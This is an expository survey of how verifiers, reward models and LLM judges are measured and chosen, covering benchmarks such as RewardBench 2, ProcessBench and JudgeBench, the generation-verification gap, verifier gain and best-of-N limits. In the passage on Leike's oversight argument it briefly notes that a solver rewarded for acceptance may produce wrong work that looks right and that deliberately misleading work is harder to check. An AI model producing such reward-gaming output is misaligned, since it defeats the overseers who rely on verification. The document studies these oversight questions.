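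Success during training poorly predicted how many fresh mutants the tests would catch. When the training mutants came only from simple rules, the agent learned to write tests that caught every mutant in every training case, but its tests caught only 66% of a fresh set. Mutants from a strong language model were harder to catch. The agent's tests caught all of them in 88% of training cases, yet caught 85% of fresh mutants.

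The fully trained verifier did better on every kind of error, so its developers would have chosen it whichever test they used. *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (Weng and Huang, 2026) describes a case where the choice of wrong answers reverses the ranking. The verifiers in this study watch a video and choose the true statement from a pair. Weng and Huang wrote two kinds of false statement for each of 400 videos. For example, if the jars in a scene are partly hidden when a phone first appears, one false statement denies that the phone ever appears, and the other says that the jars are fully visible. A verifier can reject the first just by spotting the phone, but it has to look at the jars to reject the second.

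Weng and Huang tested four models, each with and without written reasoning, and asked which of these eight verifiers a developer would pick. They made the choice using some of the videos and measured accuracy on the rest.

| How the developer chooses | Accuracy on denials | Accuracy on changed details |
|---|---|---|
| By accuracy on denials | 81.9% | 54.1% |
| By accuracy on changed details | 55.8% | 63.0% |

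Choosing a verifier by its accuracy on denials always selected a version of InternVL3.5-38B that was 81.6% accurate on them with the video and still 66.8% accurate without it. Much of its score therefore did not come from checking the video. Choosing by accuracy on changed details selected Qwen3-VL-32B, usually without written reasoning.

Changed details were the better test for this purpose because they resemble the mistakes a policy makes. Of 100 wrong answers written by a separate video model and labelled by hand, 73 got a detail wrong and only 3 denied the event. When the verifiers chose among five of this model's answers, Qwen raised accuracy from 44.0% to about 53%, and InternVL to about 48%. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The 8.9-point difference on changed details has a 95% interval from 2.5 to 15.3 points, and on one fixed split of the videos the difference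 was 4.75 points and not statistically significant.

A verifier's low score may reflect how it was asked to give its verdict as much as its ability. In another experiment, Weng and Huang used simple video puzzles, such as following an object under shuffled cups. The two videos in each pair had the same two candidate descriptions, but a different one was correct for each video. Qwen got both videos right only 9% of the time when it answered directly, but every time when it wrote out its reasoning. On the natural videos, however, reasoning lowered its accuracy on denials by 23.5 points, mostly because it failed to find the event and concluded that it never happened.

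### Consistent verdicts can still be wrong

When the models answered the cup puzzles directly, they usually gave the same answer to both videos in a pair. Their verdicts were consistent, but half were wrong. A verifier that accepts attempt C on the fraction problem every time is also perfectly consistent, and taking a majority vote over its verdicts would not help.

Developers like to measure consistency because it doesn't need correct labels. One such measure is the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, or KR-20, which comes from educational testing. For a judge that marks answers against a checklist of K items, it is

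KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / s²)

where pᵢ is the share of answers that pass item i and s² is the variance of the total marks. The coefficient is high when answers that pass one item tend to pass the others too. Nothing in the formula refers to whether the marks are right.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested whether KR-20 is still useful for evaluating a judge. Zhu built 210 short science answers, each containing a random selection of ten possible claims, so the correct marks were known from the start. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked them and gave usable verdicts on 180. KR-20 was 0.522 for its marks and 0.523 for the correct ones. The value of 0.52 therefore didn't show that the judge was unreliable, because a perfect judge would have scored almost the same.

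The KR-20 coefficient depends mainly on how much the answers differ in quality. In simulations using the judge's error rate of 4.72%, Zhu moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 just by changing the spread in answer quality. Comparing the judge's marks with the correct ones was much more useful. The judge accepted 10.4% of claims missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a developer could start by rewriting those five.

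### What happens to a threshold on new data

Accurate labels also matter for setting a threshold, since limiting errors among accepted outputs requires estimating how often those outputs are wrong. Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, studied how well this works with few labels, using 37,000 solutions by seven open models and five kinds of verifier score. The threshold was meant to keep the error rate among accepted solutions below a target, with 90% confidence.

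Such a guarantee needs at least 22 accepted solutions, all correct, to support a limit of 10%. If 10% of accepted solutions were wrong, the chance that 22 would all be right is 0.9²², or 9.8%. Trying 20 thresholds raises the minimum to 51, because each one is another chance to get a lucky result. The labelled set has to be larger than this, because accepted solutions are only part of it.

With 67 to 158 labelled school problems, the standard procedure often found no threshold it could guarantee. When the target was three-quarters of a model's usual error rate, this happened in at least 90% of trials for 15 of 21 combinations of model and score. Under the guarantee, returning no threshold counts as a success because no wrong answers are accepted. A procedure that returns a threshold in only 5% of trials could therefore miss the target in all of them and still have a 95% success rate. In one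 of Balaji's simulations, the procedure returned a threshold in 0.4% of trials, and 69% of those thresholds missed the target, though typically by a small amount.

The guarantee also assumes that new problems resemble the labelled ones. To see what happens when they don't, Balaji set thresholds on school mathematics and applied them unchanged to science, common-sense and logic questions. The target error rate for accepted answers was the model's overall error rate on the mathematics problems. The actual rate exceeded this target in 40 of the 45 cases where the new task was harder, and in none of the 27 where it was easier.

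Some of this follows from the base-rate calculation, because a harder task has fewer correct answers to accept. The verifiers also became less useful. On the new tasks, the error rate among accepted answers was typically 94% of the rate from accepting every answer, so the threshold removed few of the errors.

Best-of-N selection can push the error rate among accepted solutions above its target even when the task stays the same, because it favours wrong answers that happen to score highly. For one verifier, the error rate rose from 0.87 times the target with one candidate to 1.52 times with 32. For a stronger verifier on another model, it stayed at about 0.7 times the target.

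### How reward-model benchmarks build their items

The original RewardBench measures pairwise accuracy, so guessing scores 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) puts one correct response among four, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. A reward model that ranks each pair correctly 90% of the time would place the correct response above all three others 73% of the time, if its errors were independent. Existing models scored about 20 points lower on the new benchmark, although its new prompts may also have contributed to the drop. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased user questions to chatbots.

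Each of the six domains uses a different procedure to produce wrong responses. The last column gives the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the best model in the original results.

| Domain | Where the wrong responses come from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Ordinary answers with errors, and answers from models told to add subtle errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | Answers that break an added rule, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 |
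| Mathematics | Wrong model answers, checked by hand | 77.6 |
| Safety | Answers that comply with requests they should refuse | 96.7 |
| Focus | Answers to a slightly altered version of the question | 98.4 |
| Ties | Wrong answers to questions with several correct ones, such as naming a colour of the rainbow | 81.2 |

The average, 84.1, hides large differences. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged only 79.5 but scored 89.8 in mathematics, 12 points above the Skywork model. A developer who used the average to choose a verifier for mathematics would choose the wrong one.

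In the Ties domain, a reward model has to score every correct answer above every wrong one. It also does better if the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the differences among the correct ones. If "red" and "green" were both correct, a model that strongly preferred "red" would lose points, because training on its scores could push a policy towards always saying "red". *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves this domain out because its judges pick one best response. Published averages therefore don't always cover the same items.

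The Skywork model's score was still competitive a year later. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists it at 84.1, compared with 82.3 for a newer rubric-based system. Scores have risen further on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can detect a small inserted error even when the wrong answer has the more polished style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) gives results by difficulty. An earlier 27-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 88.9 on the easy items and 42.1 on the hard ones, which is worse than guessing. A later 8-billion-parameter version, trained on 40 million preference pairs, scored 97.6 and 93.5. These scores do not by themselves show how well a policy trained on the rewards will do.

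### How step-level benchmarks build their items

A verifier can be good at recognising wrong final answers and poor at finding where the reasoning fails. *ProcessBench* (2024) describes a benchmark in which the verifier reads a mathematics problem and a step-by-step solution, then returns the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct. People marked the first errors in the 3,400 solutions, counting unjustified assumptions and missing conditions as well as wrong calculations.

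The score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, a on solutions with an error and b on fully correct ones:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

The harmonic mean stays low if either accuracy is low. On the olympiad problems, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct recognised 97.3% of correct solutions but located the error in only 19.5% of faulty ones. The ordinary average of these is 58.4, while the harmonic mean, F1, is 32.5.

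As with the videos, which verifier does better depends on the kind of error. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a 14-billion-parameter verifier that reads the later steps of a solution before judging an earlier one. It scored 75.8 on ProcessBench, while OpenAI's older model o1-mini scored 87.9. On PRMBench, another test of step-level verifiers that also tests for unnecessary steps, the GPRM verifier scored 74.6 and o1-mini scored 68.8.

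Most ProcessBench solutions come from models that are now weak, and newer benchmarks use harder problems and stronger policies. *Hard2Verify* (2025) pairs recent olympiad questions with answers from frontier models. It counts every step that depends on an earlier mistake as wrong, whereas ProcessBench considers only the first error. According to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), the best process reward models in the original tests had balanced F1 scores (the harmonic mean of the accuracies on correct and wrong steps) between 0.35 and 0.60. *LSR-Ben* (2026) extends step-level testing to logic and science. It uses "false positives" to mean valid steps that a verifier flags as errors, rather than wrong outputs that a verifier accepts, so its error rates should be compared with care.

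For the VerifierBench part of *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 model-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral problems. Mathematicians read each proof to the end instead of stopping at the first error, because models often make a harmless slip before a serious mistake. They marked an error as fatal if it invalidated the proof and as recoverable if a small correction would fix it. The table gives some results from July 2026, in percent.

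| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1, verdict only | Balanced F1, verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh effort) | 78.9 | 73.3 | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0 | 49.0 | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 54.4 | 51.0 |

The last column requires a model to give sound reasons and find the errors as well as reach the right verdict. A language model judges the explanation by comparing it with the mathematicians' analysis, and in a check, its judgments matched people's 96.7% of the time. This requirement lowered the average score by 9 points, so some correct verdicts came with wrong or incomplete reasons.

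Claude Opus 4.8 accepted almost every valid proof but also 62% of the invalid ones. The models would probably err less often on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues removed proofs that were easy to judge and kept those on which a verifier's repeated verdicts disagreed.

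## Whether good solvers make good judges

Expert marks like those on the VerifierBench proofs are slow and expensive to collect. Solving tests are much cheaper because a program can compare a model's answers with a key. But developers who use the strongest solver as their verifier may be overpaying if judging is so much easier than solving that a weaker model would do. They may also be choosing the wrong model if strong solvers accept too many wrong answers.

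### Whether judging is the easier task

The best-known argument that judging is easier than solving comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems need. A problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It belongs to P if a computer can also find a solution quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems are not in P, although nobody has proved it. A likely example is 3-SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each. Fifty variables allow about 10¹⁵ combinations, but checking one combination takes a single pass down the list.

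Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a site like Instagram. A team of engineers may need years to write the code, but checking whether the site works takes very little time.

This matters for oversight because people may want models to do work that people can't do themselves. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike (2022) argues that people can supervise such work if evaluating it is easier than doing it, especially when other models help them evaluate. One of his examples is peer review at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. But two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, and agreement doesn't show that the decisions were right.

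Leike also gives exceptions. It is easier to sign your name than to tell whether a squiggle is your signature. Work designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. If a reviewer can't safely run a piece of code, rewriting it may be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it.

Other researchers doubt the general principle. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth traces much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, to whether verifying solutions is generally easy. According to Wentworth, Christiano thinks it is, which is a stronger claim than that verifying solutions is easier than finding them.

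The complexity argument supports neither claim in general, because NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Outside NP, checking a solution can be harder than producing one. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no method can decide for every program whether it will stop. Multiplying two large primes is also easy, but nobody knows a quick way to confirm that a large number is the product of exactly two primes without factoring it.

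Supporters can answer that supervisors are free to send back work that is hard to check and ask for something easier to check, such as a program that obviously stops, or the two primes along with their product. This works well with a cooperative solver, but rewarding a solver when its work is accepted can encourage wrong work that looks obviously right.

Part of the dispute arises because "checking" can mean either confirming a flaw that someone has pointed out or confirming that there are no flaws. The first is often easy, and Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) rely on this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, where they train models to point out flaws to people. The second requires ruling out every possible flaw. A quick look at Wei's website shows whether the pages load, but not whether the site is secure. Peer review is quick partly because reviewers don't have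 to find every error. Catching a fair share of errors may make delegation worthwhile but may not be enough for a training reward.

### How the measure changes the answer

The generation-verification gap is how much better a model is at recognising correct outputs than at producing them, under a stated measure. The measure matters because the two skills have no natural common scale. For example, a random guess at whether an answer is right or wrong succeeds half the time, while a random guess at the final score of a basketball game almost never does.

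Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 about NBA games from around 2013. At low reasoning effort, it gave the correct final score 50% of the time. When the question included a score, the model accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 84%. The table shows several ways to calculate the gap between answering and judging from these figures.

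| Measure | Calculation | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy minus generation accuracy | 84 − 50 | +34 |
| The same, after subtracting the score from guessing | (84 − 50) − 50 | −16 |
| Precision minus generation accuracy | 87 − 50 | +37 |
| Best-of-2 accuracy minus generation accuracy | 50 to 67, minus 50 | 0 to +17 |

The second row follows Davidson and colleagues' correction for verification. The correction makes the gap negative, but it also limits a perfect judge to 50 points, so a model that solved and judged perfectly would have a gap of −50. The last two rows assume that the model would judge its own answers as accurately as it judged the scores in the test. The best-of-2 gain is 17 points if the model has an even chance of being right about each game. It is zero if the model always gives the same answer about a particular game, because the model would then be choosing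 between identical answers.

A positive result in either of the last two rows requires only that the model accept correct answers more often than wrong ones. It shows that the model's verdicts are useful, but it doesn't show that judging is easier than solving, which is a much stronger claim.

### Early comparisons

Saunders and colleagues used best-of-2 selection to compare how well a model writes, judges and criticises. They fine-tuned OpenAI models to summarise one aspect of a passage, predict whether a summary had flaws, and write critiques of summaries. Their measures were as follows:

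- **Generation:** the average quality of a single summary.
- **Discrimination:** the quality of the better of two summaries, as chosen by the model's own predictions of flaws.
- **Critique:** the quality of the better of two summaries, as chosen by how severe a person finds the model's criticism of each.

Because the two summaries answer the same question, a model can't score well just by knowing which questions are hard.

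Discrimination beat generation except where a model could not do the task at all. This was expected, because selection lowers quality only if the judge does worse than chance. Discrimination also beat critique on summaries and 3-SAT, but critique did better on adding six-digit numbers and on RACE, a reading test. On summaries, the gap between discrimination and critique stayed roughly constant as the models improved.

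The models may have detected flaws that they did not put into words. But a model might also predict flaws from clues such as a careless annotator's writing style, without noticing any particular flaw. The critique measure has its own advantage, because a model can try out doubtful criticisms and let a person dismiss the bad ones. Leike found the difference surprisingly small, but worried that it did not shrink with model size.

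West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed that models learn to generate more effectively than they learn to understand, while people usually find generating harder. They compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with crowd workers on 13 language datasets, testing both writing answers and choosing among them. At least one model beat people at writing but did worse than people at choosing on 10 datasets, and both models did so on 7.

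A model's accuracy as a judge depends on which wrong answers it is shown. On XSUM, a summarisation dataset, GPT-4 always chose the correct summary when the wrong ones were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People stayed accurate on both kinds.

These results compare models with people, so they don't show that the models were worse at choosing than at writing. In the image experiments, the models that chose pictures were right more often than the separate models that generated them, but they still chose less accurately than people. GPT-4 is also far behind current models, so the comparison with people is now mainly of historical interest.

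In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had the same models solve hard questions and judge answers to them. They sampled several answers to each question from GPT-4o and kept the questions with at least one correct and one wrong answer, which gave 350 answer pairs. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and scored a point if it preferred the correct answer at least once and never preferred the wrong one. The table gives the percentage of questions solved or judged correctly.

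| Model | All: solving | All: judging | Maths: solving | Maths: judging | Coding: solving | Coding: judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 56.6 | 58.9 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6 | 64.3 | 60.7 | 66.1 | 88.1 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7 | 56.9 | 67.9 | 69.6 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3 | 47.1 | 37.5 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 26.2 |

(The original table lists 63.3 for Llama's maths solving and 67.9 for its reasoning. Only the reverse fits the number of questions in each category, so the two were probably swapped.)

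Tan and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to judge these answers is highly correlated with its ability to solve the questions. The overall scores are close, but all four models were better at judging than solving in maths, and the reverse was true in coding. A benchmark with more coding questions would therefore have made judging look harder. The coding result is also relevant to Leike's doubt about code that a reviewer can't run, since these judges only read the programs.

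The solving and judging scores aren't on the same scale either. Tan and colleagues treat 50% as the score for guessing, which is right for a judge that guesses once per pair and keeps that guess when the order is swapped. A judge that guessed again for each order would score 25%.

Later models judged much better. OpenAI's o3-mini, at high reasoning effort, scored 80.9% overall and judged every coding pair correctly. Earlier models' weakness at judging code was therefore not inherent to language models, at least for pairs of this difficulty.

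### Recognising a fact before recalling it

Comparisons between finished models can't show where a gap comes from, because nobody outside the companies that trained them knows how often a fact appeared in the training data. Davidson and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. They fine-tuned eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten differently worded statements of each fact. They then tested whether the models could supply the answer, accept a correct one and reject a wrong one. None of these questions appeared in training.

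Every model learned to verify the facts before it could produce them. At one stage, verification accuracy was well above chance while generation accuracy was still near zero. The gap usually closed with more training, but it persisted throughout training in a small Phi-4 model. The training loss did not show when the gap opened or closed.

Further training on unrelated facts reopened the gap between producing and recognising answers. The models quickly lost the ability to produce the invented answers but still recognised many of them. When Davidson and colleagues changed the answer to a question and trained the models on the new version, the models produced the new answer but accepted both the old and the new. A verifier may therefore approve an outdated answer that it would no longer give itself.

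Davidson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 by asking about facts that get different amounts of coverage: share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither produce nor verify the most obscure facts. They could verify facts with somewhat more coverage but often not produce them, and they could do both for facts with the most coverage. More reasoning effort did not meaningfully change generation accuracy or overall verification.

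The gap can be useful when someone else supplies the candidates, as the basketball figures show. Suppose two people disagree about a score from 2013 and one of them is right. If GPT 5.4 checks each claim separately and its errors are independent, it accepts only the correct one with probability 0.80 × 0.88, or 70%. It accepts only the wrong one with probability 0.20 × 0.12, or 2.4%. In the remaining cases it accepts both or neither. When asked for the score directly, it gives the right answer half the time.

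On questions about the Billboard music chart, the models were less likely to reject a song that had held the same position in a nearby week than another song chosen at random from the top ten. The size of the gap therefore depends on the wrong answer as well as on the fact and the model. The controlled experiments added facts to models that were already trained, so the course of learning may differ when the facts are part of a model's original training.

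### Verifier gain

The best solver might still be the best judge, even if judging is often easier. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) measured the solving skill of 37 open models on nine datasets, including arithmetic, logic puzzles and factual questions. They also studied how solving skill relates to judging in 21 models that had gone through post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and reason.

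Their main measure, verifier gain, is the verifier's precision minus the solver's accuracy. It estimates the improvement from rejection sampling, in which the solver keeps answering until the verifier accepts. With p as the solver's accuracy, T as the verifier's true positive rate and F as its false positive rate,

gain = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F) − p

which can be rearranged as

gain = p(1 − p)(T − F) / (pT + (1 − p)F)

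The gain is positive whenever T is larger than F, and it can't exceed 1 − p. As a made-up example, suppose a solver is right 80% of the time, and a developer can have either the solver itself or a model from another family check the answers.

| Verifier | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | Precision | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The solver itself | 97% | 60% | 85.6% | 86.6% | +6.6 |
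| A model from another family | 80% | 10% | 82.0% | 97.0% | +17.0 |

The solver is the more accurate judge only because most of the answers are correct. The other model is more useful if the developer can run the extra attempts needed when that model rejects correct answers.

Lu and colleagues checked the measure by running rejection sampling on 144 pairs of solvers and verifiers. Predicted gains correlated more closely with actual gains when solvers made ten attempts per question than when they made three, as expected, because the measure assumes unlimited attempts.

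Even when the correlation is high, the predicted gain can be the wrong size. Suppose a solver always gets one question right and another wrong, and the verifier accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones. Across both questions, about 91% of accepted answers are correct, so the predicted gain over the solver's 50% accuracy is 41 points. But more attempts will never produce a correct answer to the second question, so the actual gain is zero. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating the share of accepted answers that are correct for each question, then averaging across questions.

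### Better solvers accept more of their own mistakes

In Lu and colleagues' experiments, better solvers tended to be more accurate verifiers, but they also accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from models in the same family. They accepted slightly fewer wrong answers from other families. Verifier gain was smallest when models checked their own work, and better solvers gained no more from doing so than weaker ones.

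Strong solvers gain less partly because they have less room to improve. A solver with 80% accuracy can gain at most 20 points, while one with 40% accuracy can gain up to 60, so small gains don't necessarily mean poor judging. The rise in false acceptance is stronger evidence of poor judging, because a solver's accuracy doesn't limit its false positive rate in this way.

Lu and colleagues suggest that strong reasoning models gain little from checking their own answers because they have already checked them while solving. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. If a model has already corrected the mistakes it can detect, it is likely to miss the remaining ones again. This would explain both the higher false acceptance and the smaller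 gains, though counting phrases doesn't show how well the checks worked.

Lu and colleagues could compare models before and after post-training in two families. Post-training improved solving by an average of 35.4% for Qwen3 and 8.2% for Qwen2.5. In both families, it also made the models accept more of their own wrong answers, but it increased the gain from using them to check other families' work.

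They then looked for a more general pattern by measuring how similar two models' solutions were. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own, and across 108 cross-family pairs the gain fell as similarity rose. Similarity is hard to separate from skill here. Two models may write similar solutions because both are strong, and a strong solver's mistakes may be harder to detect whichever model judges them.

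The gains from verification also varied by task, and were larger on Sudoku, 3-SAT and mathematics than on factual questions. Lu and colleagues argue that this is because checking a fact takes the same knowledge as supplying it, but Davidson and colleagues found that checking often takes less. The gains on factual questions may instead be smaller because benchmarks such as MMLU and GPQA are normally multiple-choice. A solver that picks from a list is already recognising the answer, so a verifier has little advantage over it.

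Gains were also small for matrix multiplication. Multiplying both sides by a random vector exposes a wrong product with high probability after a few tries, using far fewer operations than recomputing it, although Lu and colleagues write that checking a product offers no shortcut. A model that doesn't use this method still has to do the whole calculation, so verification can be hard for a model even when an easy check exists.

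### When the judge solves the problem first

The fraction problem shows how a judge's own solution can affect its verdicts. A judge might work out the answer itself and accept every attempt that matches. If one such judge forgets to double the 7, it gets 7, so it accepts attempts C to F and rejects the two correct ones. If another misreads the denominator, it gets 14/11 and accepts only H. Neither judge solves the problem, but the first accepts four of the six wrong answers and the second accepts one.

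Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers often work out their own answer for comparison. They divided problems into four levels of difficulty, based on the average pass rate of their 15 models. Verifiers accepted more correct answers as problems became easier, but their ability to reject wrong answers showed no clear trend. When verifiers rejected correct answers to hard problems, 39.1% of the rejections contained a mistake in the verifier's own solution. A verifier that can't solve a problem is therefore likely to reject correct answers to it, although more than half of the rejections in this sample had some other cause.

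*No Free Labels* (Krumdick et al., 2025) likewise found that a judge's performance depends significantly on whether it can answer the question itself. An average solving score doesn't show this, because a model that solves 80% of problems may still judge answers to the other 20% poorly.

The solver's skill mainly affected how well verifiers caught mistakes. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much better solver. Zhou and colleagues found that weak solvers more often make errors that are easy to see, such as contradicting themselves. When strong solvers go wrong, they tend to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

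In this example the verifier and the stronger solver are both Qwen models, so their similarity may explain part of the drop. But nearly all the verifiers showed the same pattern, including those from other families. Errors in the benchmark's answer key could also contribute. If the key is wrong, a strong solver's correct answer counts as a mistake, and so does a good verifier's decision to accept it.

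Across all problems, solving skill and balanced accuracy were strongly correlated. The relationship changed when Zhou and colleagues separated the problems by difficulty:

| Average pass rate of the 15 models | How judging changed with the verifier's solving skill |
|---|---|
| 10–30% (hard) | Levelled off at about 65% balanced accuracy in mathematics; flat in the other subjects |
| 40–50% (medium) | Rose steadily, with a correlation above 0.9 |
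| 80–90% (easy) | Rose steadily at first, then sharply among the best solvers |

The verifiers did worse than chance on hard questions about reasoning in natural language. Choosing a better solver therefore helped least on these questions, where a developer would most want a reliable judge.

Most of these models had between 2 and 72 billion parameters, and the strongest was GPT-4o, which current models have long overtaken. Zhou and colleagues also tested reasoning models and Qwen3-235B. They still found that verifiers accept correct answers more often on easier problems and that stronger solvers make mistakes that are harder to catch, although longer reasoning improved the verifiers. What counts as a hard problem has changed since then, so the boundaries in the table shouldn't be applied to current models.

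### What generation accuracy can stand in for

Generation accuracy is a reasonable first filter for general models not trained specifically to judge. It can rule out models far too weak for the task, and it gives some idea of how often a verifier will reject correct answers because it can't find them itself. It is less helpful for choosing among the best models, because a correlation across models of very different sizes can be strong even if the ranking of the top few is close to random. On the VerifierBench proofs, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted more than twice as many invalid proofs as GPT-5.5, and a developer would be unlikely to predict that difference from solving scores.

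Training a model to judge further weakens the connection between solving and judging ability. The implicit reward model that recognised Hamiltonian cycles almost perfectly could not generate one, and judge training improved the small Qwen models' verdicts much more than solver training did. On JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues found that a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned as a judge scored 53.4%, compared with 40.9% for the ordinary model and 52.3% for the ordinary 70-billion-parameter version. A developer who chose a judge by solving ability would have little reason to consider the smaller model.

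Even a perfect measure of a verifier's solving skill would not be enough to predict how many of a particular policy's wrong answers it will accept. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B, although its own solving skill was the same in both cases. If half of each policy's answers were correct and it accepted 95% of those, its precision would be 75% for Llama-3.1-8B and 53% for Qwen3-32B, compared with 50% from accepting every answer. Measuring a verifier's false positive rate on a policy requires labeling some of that policy's own answers as right or wrong and checking which ones the verifier accepts.

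## Whether better discrimination gives better selection and training

A verifier's true and false positive rates on a policy's answers describe its average behaviour. As a developer draws more samples, the result of best-of-N selection depends more on the few answers that score near the maximum. Training uses the scores of all the sampled answers, so the qualities a verifier needs for training differ from those it needs for selection.

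### Selection depends on the highest scores

Suppose a policy answers a question correctly 20% of the time, and two verifiers, X and Y, rate each answer low, medium or high.

| Verifier | Correct answers rated low / medium / high | Wrong answers rated low / medium / high | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5% / 85% / 10% | 90% / 5% / 5% | 0.91 |
| Y | 30% / 50% / 20% | 60% / 39.5% / 0.5% | 0.69 |

The next table gives the chance, in percent, that best-of-N returns a correct answer, with ties broken at random.

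| Verifier | N = 1 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 100 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 33 | 56 | 51 | 40 | 33 | 33 |
| Y | 20 | 26 | 44 | 58 | 75 | 90 | 91 |

Verifier X separates correct from wrong answers much better overall than verifier Y, and it is the better choice for selecting among up to eight samples. But X gives its top rating to two correct answers and four wrong ones out of every 100. With enough samples, some answer always gets the top rating, and two times in three that answer is wrong. Y gives its top rating to ten correct answers for every wrong one.

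Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, work out the general rule. The ROC curve plots a verifier's true positive rate against its false positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. If p is the policy's accuracy on a question and s is the slope of the curve where false positives are close to zero, then with unlimited samples

accuracy of best-of-N = sp / (sp + 1 − p)

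The slope is how many times more likely a correct answer is than a wrong one to get the very highest scores. It is 2 for X and 40 for Y. The limit is 100% only if some correct answers score higher than every wrong answer the policy could produce.

With two samples, by contrast, a higher AUC always gives better selection. Best-of-2 improves on the accuracy of a single sample by exactly p(1 − p)(2 × AUC − 1), where AUC is measured on that question alone. But results with few samples are a poor guide to results with many. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for any results observed up to some number of samples, one verifier could match them almost exactly and then fall to 0% accuracy as samples are added, while another could match them and rise to 100%. Accuracy can't fall as the number of samples grows if a higher score always means a higher chance of being correct. X breaks this condition, because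 its medium-rated answers are correct more often than its high-rated ones. The decline that Cobbe and colleagues saw beyond 400 candidates fits the same pattern.

To test the theory, Dorner and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each of a few school problems and had several verifiers score them. On one problem, the verifiers gave almost identical results up to three samples and then diverged, as predicted from their ROC curves. Across all the problems, verifiers with 4 and 32 billion parameters performed equally well at first, but their results differed noticeably as the number of samples grew.

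They also find that if the ROC curve is concave, as it usually is, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of samples, because it stops early when a good answer turns up. Both methods approach the same limit in accuracy as the number of samples grows. Rejection sampling is less convenient, since a developer can't fix the number of samples in advance or easily draw them in parallel.

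### A ceiling that more samples can't raise

Software tests give only a pass or a fail, so the ceiling on accuracy from resampling is the share of passing programs that are correct. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this share on two sets of short programming tasks. They used each benchmark's original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of hidden tests to judge whether programs were correct. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often than those from stronger models. Some models' passing programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so those models would never match a single GPT-4o attempt, however many programs they wrote.

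Stroebl and colleagues also tested a scoring rule that gave 1 point for each correct program and subtracted a set number of points for each wrong program that passed, with no penalty for computation. When the penalty for a false positive was four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted. Extra attempts lowered the score because the easy tasks are solved within a few tries, and a program that finally passes on one of the remaining, harder tasks is more likely to be wrong. The effect varied a lot between models, and false positives rose much more slowly for the Code Llama family than for Llama-3.1-70B. The models and tasks are now old, so the best number of attempts will differ today, but the ceiling follows from arithmetic and applies to any verifier that sometimes passes wrong answers.

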